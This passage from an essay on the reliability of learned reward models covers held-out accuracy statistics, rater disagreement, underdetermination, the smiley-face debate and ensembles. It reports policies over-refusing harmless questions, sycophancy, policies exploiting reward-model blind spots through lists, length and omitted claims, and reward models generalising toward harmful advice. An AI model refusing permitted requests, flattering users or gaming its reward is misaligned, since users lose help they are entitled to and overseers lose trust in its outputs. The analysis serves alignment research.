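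Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how warrant passes along such a chain and argues that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. Both points matter for learned specifications, because a company can choose raters carefully and document every step and still end up with a network that scores answers by their length. A network trained to recognise happiness from photographs of smiling faces might learn only to recognise smiles.

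Durán himself denies that accuracy is enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to label people as criminal or non-criminal from more than 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original result was not just overfitting.

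Durán argues that this network's output wouldn't justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no information about either. He wants evidence that a system's concepts are connected to established knowledge, and that other researchers have examined its results. This seems right, but it means the theory no longer relies on performance alone. If we also have to explain why the features a network uses are relevant to the property, justification again depends partly on meaning.

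### Rare but serious errors

Another objection is that a success rate measures how often a system makes errors but not how bad they are. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that one egregious error can be enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán (2025) responds to him in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

The first Ariane 5 rocket illustrates the problem. Its guidance software included modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4, which flew differently. During the launch, the software tried to store a number representing horizontal velocity in a format that can only hold values up to 32,767. The number was too big, and the rocket was destroyed about 37 seconds after launch.

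Durán replies that some serious errors are random bad luck, so they need not change anyone's view of a system. To find out whether an error is random, he suggests running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic, which means the evidence for the system's reliability was inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. For example, a face recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people start wearing masks. NarxCare, a system for flagging possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

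Few of a safety classifier's misses would count as bad luck on this test. The classifier's scores are repeatable, so a harmful request that gets through once will probably get through again, and an attacker who finds such a request can keep using it. Durán's approach would help developers work out which check was missing, but often only after the harm has happened.

### The demand for guarantees

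Some theorists of reward learning hold that purely empirical methods cannot provide adequate assurance for very powerful AI systems, however good the test results. They want quantitative guarantees based on explicit assumptions that other people can audit. A mature science of how networks work internally might provide such guarantees, but they think it is advancing too slowly. The alternative is to prove theorems about learning, for example that a training method will arrive at a good reward function given enough data, or that optimising a slightly wrong reward function can lose only a limited amount of true reward.

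This position does not require a formal semantics for the score. A theorem could show that a learned reward function is close to the intended one even if nobody can interpret either function. The theorem would replace the inference from test results to untested cases with a deduction from stated assumptions.

Those assumptions must include an account of how people's judgments relate to what they want, and no such account is likely to be exactly right. The same theorists therefore ask how much the learned reward changes when the account is slightly wrong. A guarantee could still be valuable if small mistakes about human psychology cause only small errors in the reward, but if they cause large errors, a correct theorem may offer little protection. Proof alone cannot establish how large the mistakes about psychology are, so even this approach needs evidence about how people judge.

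## What held-out accuracy shows, and what the labels measure

Suppose a company tests its reward model on 2,000 held-out comparisons, and the model's ranking matches the rater's in 1,800 of them, an accuracy of 90%. Its accuracy on all possible comparisons of the same kind would probably be slightly different, and statistics can bound the difference.

### What 2,000 fresh comparisons establish

Count each comparison as 1 if the network agrees with the rater and 0 if it doesn't. If the true accuracy is p, each result has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n independent results has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. With a sample this large, the average is close to normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Putting the measured accuracy in place of p gives the interval

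0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 2,000) = 0.90 ± 0.013

or about 88.7% to 91.3%. If the company repeated the test many times with fresh comparisons, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true accuracy. Four times as many comparisons would halve the width.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the network works, so held-out tests suit a specification that nobody can read. But it holds only if the company stops changing the network before the test, the comparisons are independent, and the cases in use come from the same source as the test cases, in the same proportions.

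These conditions often fail in practice. If a company tests 20 reward models that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 91.3% on average by luck. The 2,000 comparisons may also come from only 200 prompts. If the network gets all ten comparisons for a prompt right or wrong together, the test gives only as much information as 200 independent comparisons, and the margin grows to about 4 points.

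A change in the mix of cases can cause a larger error. A network that is right on 95% of routine comparisons and 70% of difficult ones has an accuracy of 90% when there are four routine comparisons for every difficult one. If the two kinds are equally common in use, its accuracy falls to 82.5%, far outside the interval. A larger sample from the original mix would have made the company more confident in the 90% figure without revealing this drop.

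Overall accuracy also reveals little about rare cases. If one comparison in a thousand involves a dangerous kind of request, a test of 2,000 will contain about two of them, and has a 13.5% chance of containing none. Getting all of them wrong would lower a network's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet a service with ten million requests a day would receive about 10,000 such requests daily. To measure accuracy on them as precisely as overall accuracy, the company would need about 2,000 of them. It could draw two million comparisons at random or search for dangerous cases specifically, but a search requires someone to have already thought of the danger.

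### Why learning needs assumptions

A sceptic might doubt that success on past cases is evidence of success on new ones. In machine learning, this doubt takes the form of the no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal.

A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. The two untried kinds could turn out in four ways: both tasty, neither tasty, only the first tasty, or only the second tasty. Any prediction about the two is completely right in one case, half right in two, and completely wrong in one. If all four cases are equally likely, every method of prediction has an expected accuracy of 50%, including predicting the opposite of whatever happened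 before.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data (cross-validation) is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the calculation assumes what it seems to prove, that learning is impossible, by treating all situations as equally likely. If every way of labelling the untried bowls is equally likely, each label is in effect a separate coin toss, and past bowls carry no information about it. In their view, the theorems show that no algorithm learns well in every situation, so anything that learns from data must favour some patterns over others.

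Many standard algorithms make this explicit by taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate functions, which statisticians call a model. A common algorithm picks the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the training data. If the set is not too rich, theorems show that with enough data this candidate will be nearly as good as the best one in the set. This justifies minimising training errors rather than maximising them, whichever set one starts with, but it gives no reason to think the set contains a good function. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that an algorithm can be justified relative to a model, although no model has an absolute justification.

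A reward model's candidate functions are those that the network can represent and that training tends to find. No theorem shows that any of them closely matches human judgment. A held-out test can provide evidence that one does, since a network could hardly match 1,800 of 2,000 choices made by raters if those choices were coin tosses. The confidence interval around this 90% agreement rate depends on random sampling, not on any assumption about the pattern in people's judgments.

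The company needs a further assumption to use the reward model outside the sampled population. If it tested the model on requests in English and wants to use it for requests in Welsh, it has to assume that Welsh speakers judge answers in much the same way and that the network processes the two languages similarly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on philosophers who defend particular inductions by citing facts specific to each case, and who deny that induction needs a general principle that the world is suited to it. The company can defend its assumption about Welsh in this way by studying Welsh speakers and the network, but the English test results will not justify it.

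### Does accuracy predict usefulness?

Even a correct estimate of accuracy may not show how well a reward model works. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends on the pairs of answers used to measure it. Most benchmarks use a fixed collection of pairs from various sources, but during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

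Researchers can check this by comparing reward models' test scores with the results of using them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for this purpose. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have been trained on them. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

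On most RewardBench 2 questions, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on the original RewardBench. A model that beats any single wrong answer 90% of the time would pick the right answer only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. Scores on the two benchmarks also matched less closely for other developers' models than for those the team trained itself. Malik and colleagues take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the older test.

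The benchmark was a good predictor of how reward models performed in best-of-N selection. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, which included mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The linear correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of the answers it chose was 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks, against 17 reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but above a modest level, higher accuracy brought little improvement. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that a comparable model had reached by training directly on the preference data.

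The exceptions were reward models built from a different starting model than the policy, or trained on a different range of prompts. Policies trained against these did much worse, even when the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The reward models and the policy all came from the Llama 3.1 family but started from different versions of it. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model, instead of using the finished reward model.

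Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from one starting model after reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairings in which they knew the "truth" exactly. For each pairing they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when they optimised it for the proxy:

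(true reward after optimising the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward after optimising the truth − true reward at the start)

If optimising the true reward would raise it from 1 to 3, and optimising the proxy raises it to 2, the policy achieves half the possible improvement. Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with nearly the same accuracy could still lead to quite different results. The experiment reversed labels at random, which is a fairly mild kind of error. It did not include a habit shared among raters, which would push every label in the same direction.

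Wen and colleagues found that drawing the test answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the prediction. All of their reward models and policies came from the same starting model, so this result does not test Malik and colleagues' finding that shared lineage matters. The quality of the test answers mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative tests compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because the policy soon stops giving bad answers as it trains. For best-of-N selection, which changes the outputs less, comparing middling answers with poor ones was more useful.

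Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences. Two reward models might both score answer A above answer B, one by 0.1 and the other by 2. They are equally accurate on this pair, but if the base policy gives the two answers equal probability and the penalty β is 1, the ideal policy would choose A 52% of the time under the first model and 88% under the second. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that how well training works depends on both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores over a policy's answers.

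A single accuracy figure also doesn't specify whose judgments it refers to. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. A language model wrote one answer that met criteria drawn up for that user and another that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated both kinds of answer as good in general, but on the user's criteria they gave the matching answers about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

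No reward model picked the matching answer more than about 76% of the time. Most of the models saw only the question and the two answers, with no information about the user, so some of their success probably came from the matching answers being better in general. In questions about society and culture, for instance, annotators rated the matching answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the others 4.30. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark predict how well best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning satisfy the individual user more accurately than scores on earlier personal benchmarks do.

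### When the label misses the property

Testing the trained policy directly avoids some of these problems, but it usually means asking people which outputs they approve of. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the reward model was also trained on human approval, so failures in training and evaluation will be correlated. If a confident tone fools raters, they will reward it in both the training data and the test.

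In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a measurement tracks the property it is named after. A reward model might predict raters' choices perfectly and still measure helpfulness or harmlessness poorly, if those choices depend on something else.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports an example from training policies to balance several goals. The researchers measured harmlessness with a small reward model trained on the "harmless" part of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons that Anthropic released. When they gave harmlessness most of the weight, the policies began refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model scored these refusals well, but a second harmlessness model kept out of training scored them badly.

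The difference between a good and a bad reward score is weak evidence by itself, since the zero point is only a convention. The policies' behaviour is stronger evidence, because training makes an answer more probable only if it scores better than the alternatives. A likely explanation is that many conversations in the harmless data are attempts to get a model to say something harmful, so raters had good reason to prefer refusals. A held-out test from the same data would contain the same kind of conversation, so a network that had simply learned to favour refusals could do well on it.

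Some published tests have the same weakness. Each safety question in RewardBench 2 combines one answer that declines the request with three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred declining would score very well. When Lee and colleagues used BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that really are harmful, the problem disappeared because refusing was the right response. The reward model hadn't improved, but its mistake no longer affected the results.

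The score may also have been right about harmlessness, since refusing to discuss yogurt harms almost nobody. The researchers could call it a mistake only because they meant more by "harmless" than "does no harm", perhaps that a model should refuse only when there is a reason to. They could not have learned from the labels which meaning the raters had in mind.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters often disagree, which limits how accurate any network can be. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's training labellers.

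If two raters agree 72.6% of the time, the highest rate at which a network can match a single rater is between about 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If raters split 83.6% to 16.4% on every pair, two picked at random would agree 0.836² + 0.164² = 72.6% of the time, and a network that always predicted the majority's choice would match a single rater 83.6% of the time. If raters were instead unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would agree equally often, but no network could match a single rater more than 72.6% of the time.

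Accuracy of 90% on single labels from raters like these would be implausibly high. A company that reports such a figure has probably tested its network on clearer pairs or on the combined judgments of several raters. A network that scores 80% may already predict the majority's choice almost perfectly, so more training would improve it little.

To look for doubtful labels, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their scores. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was higher for the answer the rater had rejected, even though the models had been trained on those labels. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data where the average scores differed most from the raters' labels did worse than chance on the validation set, and reversing those labels improved their performance. In other pairs, the two answers were about equally good. For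 example, when a user asked for help with a running routine, one answer was to ask what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other was to ask what kind of program the user was looking for.

A vote among networks can find labels that break the general pattern, but it cannot show that the pattern is right. If most raters preferred long answers, the vote would flag the label from a careful rater who chose the short one.

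Developers can also raise agreement by discarding contested cases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators judge which response in each pair was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". Agreement in the raw data was 0.489, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, removed the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely, and excluded the 22% with no clear overall preference. Agreement rose to 0.878.

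Part of that rise is automatic, since keeping the most similar judgments increases agreement. The filtering makes sense for training because contested labels provide little training signal. But if developers filter the test set the same way, the accuracy figure covers only the cases that people easily agree on.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that small changes in wording can change their answers. The researchers looked for the same behaviour in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people had rated the same or similar material more than once on a scale of about 100 points.

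On different occasions, one PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", followed by an offer of help). Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the greeting gave the annotator nothing to have a preference about, but someone could reasonably see the neutral answer as balanced at one moment and evasive at another. In PluriHarms, an annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

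These are extreme examples. For the PluriHarms prompt pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. The comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, three of them equivalent, so these percentages could change a lot with other prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so their errors may not cancel out as random errors tend to. Part of this link between inconsistency and lower ratings could come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the least consistent annotators changed whether the majority judged the prompt harmful. The researchers leave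 open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce better reward models.

Consistency does not guarantee validity either. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical, and each could apply that meaning consistently for months. Averaging their labels would combine three different measurements under one name, and asking each annotator the same questions again would not reveal the difference.

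Raters' judgments also depend on what they believe about the system. A rater comparing two routes for a robot may prefer the shorter one along a cliff if they assume the robot never slips. If the trained robot sometimes slips, the longer route would have been the better choice. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in an experiment that changing human raters' beliefs about an agent's abilities changed the preferences they gave.

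Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, could arise in a similar way. A rater with a mistaken belief may prefer the answer that agrees with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists preferences for fluent but wrong answers and for longer answers among the common errors in this kind of data. If the same raters label the test set, a reward model that has learned to favour agreeable answers would have higher held-out accuracy as a result.

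*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gives some indirect evidence that such surface features matter. Ten language models trained on HH-RLHF all scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four simple measurements, including an answer's length and whether it was a refusal, raised the best result to 0.84. Combinations of these measurements helped predict what raters chose, but each had only a weak effect individually, so the labels do not simply record length or refusal.

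### Preferences as a substitute for values

Even stable, well-informed preferences may not be what developers set out to capture. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% did not specify which group's values they addressed. One paper included being "sycophantic" among the preferences to optimise for, although other researchers regard it as a failure.

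The reviewers searched for papers that cite four well-known ones, most of them about learning from human feedback, so it isn't surprising that most of the sample relied on preferences. The reviewers also disagreed in their own ratings. On whether a paper defined value at all, pairs of reviewers agreed 75% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.22 on a scale that corrects for chance. On whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing, they agreed 51% of the time. The finding about preferences is firmer, with 86% agreement.

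*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out the "thick" content of values. Calling a remark cruel both describes and condemns it, and people can argue about whether the description fits. A reward model trained on comparisons may learn to score cruel remarks low, but each label records only that the rater preferred another remark, not whether the rater objected to cruelty, bad grammar or length.

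As Smart and colleagues note, the InstructGPT researchers wrote that their method aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with human values in general. Held-out labels from the same group are a reasonable test of that narrower goal.

### Can better labels close the gap?

Defenders of learned specifications can reply that most of these faults lie in how people collected the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends fact-checking and expert labels where answers may be fluent but wrong, specific written guidelines where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and regular audits to catch raters whose standards drift.

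Careful data collection appears to make a large difference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compare results on the hard chat questions in the original RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. Reward models built on a large Llama 3 model scored no more than 60% when trained on HH-RLHF or either of two other public datasets. The same model scored over 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, a smaller and more carefully collected dataset. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so better labelling may not explain the whole gain. Even so, the researchers later used fewer than 7,000 comparisons, together with HelpSteer2's ratings, to train a reward model whose overall score of 94.1% was the highest on RewardBench at the time.

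The annotators had explained each choice in writing, and the researchers trained some networks to write such an explanation before giving a verdict. These networks scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for networks of the same design trained to give only the verdict. The explanations may still help people audit the labels, since a reader can see whether a rater objected to a factual error or just to the tone.

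The choice of raters matters too. If Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only 63% of the time, replacing one group with the other would change more than a third of the labels. That doesn't show that the researchers' labels were better, though for questions with a factual answer, such as whether a drug dose is safe, a pharmacist's label is clearly better than a layperson's. Screening raters by background seems a less promising way to avoid inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of it, and that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They suggest repeating a few questions in every dataset, which takes little extra work and shows which kinds of question produce unstable answers.

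Written rubrics address the ambiguity of words like "helpful" more directly. In Ma and colleagues' study, annotators given the user's criteria clearly separated answers that were both good by general standards. The test was easy because a language model had written one answer to meet the criteria and the other to avoid them, but even the best reward model without the criteria got about a quarter of the pairs wrong.

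A rubric covers only the mistakes its writers thought to include. A line such as "answers questions that pose no danger" would have penalized refusals to discuss yogurt, as long as the rated prompts included some harmless ones. Lee and colleagues noticed the refusals only after training their policies and scoring the answers with a second reward model.

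## Different functions that fit the same judgments

Even if a company's raters are experts who agree with one another and judge exactly the property the company cares about, its reward model could still learn the wrong function. Any set of judgments leaves out most of the answers a system could give, and many functions can match those judgments while differing on the remaining answers. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

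Suppose raters compare answers to factual questions and prefer the one with more correct facts. In the training data, every answer happens to use 20 words for each fact. One function, F, counts the correct facts, and another, L, divides the number of words by 20.

| Answer | Correct facts | Words | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair 1, chosen | 3 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Training pair 1, rejected | 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
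| Training pair 2, chosen | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Training pair 2, rejected | 2 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| New pair, concise answer | 4 | 40 | 4 | 2 |
| New pair, padded answer | 2 | 100 | 2 | 5 |

Each training answer gets the same score from F as from L, so the two functions have the same loss. They would also have the same accuracy on any held-out test whose answers used 20 words per fact. On the new pair, F predicts an 88% chance that a rater prefers the concise answer, and L predicts 5%.

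Infinitely many other functions fit too. For any w between 0 and 1, the mixture wF + (1 − w)L gives the training answers the same scores again. On the new pair, the concise answer's lead under the mixture is

2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3

so the mixture prefers the concise answer if w is above 0.6 and the padded one if w is below it. Unlike adding a constant to every score, changing w can reverse a preference.

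A million more comparisons at 20 words per fact would not help the company choose between F and L. A single label on the new pair would help a lot, since a rater is about 19 times as likely to choose the concise answer under F as under L. But before anyone can collect that label, someone has to realise that facts and length need separating.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general problem in the 1950s with an invented colour word. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, though the two claims differ about emeralds not examined before that date. Kripke drew a similar puzzle about meaning from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. He imagined someone who has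 only added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. Addition gives 125, but the person's past answers also fit "quaddition", which matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about this person's past makes addition the rule they meant. Goodman's puzzle applies to the network, which may extend the labels in an unexpected direction, and Kripke's applies to the raters, whose past judgments may not settle what they would count as correct in a case they have never considered.

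### The smiley-face dispute

The best-known argument about underdetermination in AI concerns a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*. Hibbard suggested building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recogniser into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced their behaviour and the recogniser served as the specification for a superintelligence.

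Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a 2006 draft book chapter. He asked whether the recogniser would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with those values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that this scenario requires an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person. He pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell them apart.

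In a public email, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell smiles from molecular smileys, but said that this did not answer his objection. Any computer can check whether two pictures differ by comparing their pixels. That doesn't settle whether they belong in the same class, because nothing in a picture marks it as a positive or negative example. He described training data with three smiles as positive examples and various dogs, cats, boats and a car as negative ones. Later the AI meets galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. Counting the smileys as either positive or negative would fit the training data.

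Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a story about the US Army that he says may not be true. Researchers train a network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos with tanks and 50 without. It classifies another 100 photos perfectly, but does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. In the email, Yudkowsky adds that researchers who wanted a weather detector could have used the same photos and labels, and been dismayed to find that their network detected tanks.

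He also makes a counting argument like the one about the bowls of oatmeal. There are so many possible black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels that nobody could label more than a negligible share of them. For any given unlabelled picture, exactly half of the functions that fit the labels call it positive. The choice between these functions therefore depends almost entirely on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

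Hibbard was right that a capable system could tell the cases apart, but as Yudkowsky argued, this ability does not determine how the system will classify them. Still, the counting argument does not show that a bad classification is likely, because that would require a network to be equally likely to learn any of the remaining functions. This resembles the assumption in the no-free-lunch theorems that Sterkenburg and Grünwald rejected. Yudkowsky concludes only that the bias that makes learning possible need not match what people want.

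By 2006 Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to keep learning to recognise people's emotions, instead of having that recognition hard-wired as he had earlier proposed. In a 2004 paper he had also proposed letting expressions of human agreement correct its definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the system would then need to classify agreement correctly, and might count tiny speakers chirping approval as agreement. Continued learning helps when people see a new case in time to label it, but it helps less if the system acts on its own classification first.

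The intended classification may not exist yet. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over ending her life support. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not teach an AI what to do in her case. Nobody then was on life support, so an expert rater would not have had to think about it and would have had no settled view for the labels to record.

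### What language models changed

Later critics think Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about inductive bias. In *Magical Categories* he mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess from winning and losing sequences of moves. Networks trained on records of games now play chess, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, evaluates positions with a neural network. Language models also correctly answer "no" when asked whether it would be good to tile the galaxy with molecular smileys. The critics conclude that the number of possible functions is of little use in predicting which one a network will learn.

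The answer about smileys is weaker evidence for this than the chess programs are. Yudkowsky's example has been on the web for about twenty years, so language models have probably trained on discussions of it. Some of his defenders also point out that a system that had only learned to please raters would give the same answer.

Matthew Barnett made a more careful argument in 2023. He distinguished building a function that rates how good an outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would, from getting a powerful AI to pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. He thought that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected both tasks to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to solving the first. Anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4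 cared about human values or that the second task had become easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgments. He thought the difficulty was always getting values into an AI's preferences, which an accurate predictive model does not do. Another defender of his position argued that the world corrects an AI's false beliefs, because they lead to mistakes elsewhere, but does not correct its values in the same way. A critic answered that training can correct values too, using as many examples as developers choose to include.

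One reply compared consulting GPT-4 to phoning a stranger and asking what is good, which is also easy and does not make AI safer. Barnett's supporters thought the comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and lack context, whereas developers can build a language model into a system and have it judge every decision.

Barnett's function is close to what developers now call a generative reward model. If it judges as well as an ordinary person, then training on human text has already ruled out a great many bad candidate functions, probably including the one that counts molecular smileys as happy people. This makes Hibbard's general plan look much more practical than it did in 2006. But the evidence comes from questions that people thought to ask and could answer themselves, while Yudkowsky was worried about questions that people wouldn't think to ask or couldn't answer.

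### Reward models trained on the same judgments

Real reward models differ in ways that resemble the toy example. For instance, the two harmlessness models that Lee and colleagues used scored refusals to discuss yogurt differently, but they may have been trained on different data. To test for underdetermination, researchers have to keep the judgments the same and vary something else.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did this with T5, a family of language models from Google. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes on general text before training them on human preferences. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, the researchers then trained each copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size.

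The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on conversations with an assistant, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

Models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Two models that are each right 71.4% of the time could disagree about as many as 57% of the pairs. When the researchers had two reward models from different pretraining runs each choose the best of 16 answers, the models chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

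Some of those choices may have been between answers of nearly equal quality, so the scores are stronger evidence than the choices themselves. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the chosen answer significantly lower scores than models from the same run did, and this gap persisted in larger models. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers were also less similar, especially when the penalty for moving away from the base policy was small. The pretraining seed contains no information about what people prefer, yet it affected which answers the finished reward models scored highest.

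### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can combine several into an ensemble, so that an answer has to score well with most of them. But each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt, which would make the median or minimum across models meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

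They tested ensembles of five reward models on the Reddit summaries, using each ensemble to pick the best of up to 64 summaries. A larger reward model compared the picks with summaries from the policy without any selection. With the largest reward models, the picks rated higher 85.3% of the time for an average single model, 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble from five different runs. The larger model had been trained on the same comparisons as the models being tested and could share their faults. Ratings from a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons also favoured ensembles, but they showed more cases in which heavier training had made the answers worse.

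Ensembles did not help when every member had learned the same unintended preference. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. Summaries became twice as long and contained more text copied from the original posts. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer possible errors.

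Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases that resemble the training data, but may all err in the same direction on cases far from it. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right about unfamiliar answers. Oprea and Bâra, summarising later work, report that averaging the weights of several reward models also improves robustness but leaves blind spots that a policy can exploit.

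### Which candidate does a network choose?

Several functions can fit the same judgments, and which one a reward model learns depends partly on its base model, the language model from which developers build it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. Their values differed, even when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. The researchers traced the difference to the probabilities that the pretrained models already gave to different words.

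Networks may also learn a broader preference than the data requires. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer gave harmful advice, in eight areas including medicine, money and home safety. Both "prefer harmful advice in these areas" and "prefer harm" fit this data. On open-ended general questions, the reward models also preferred harmful answers, while a control trained on benign data did not. The same tendency could be useful, since a model trained to prefer good advice in a few areas might learn to prefer good advice in general.

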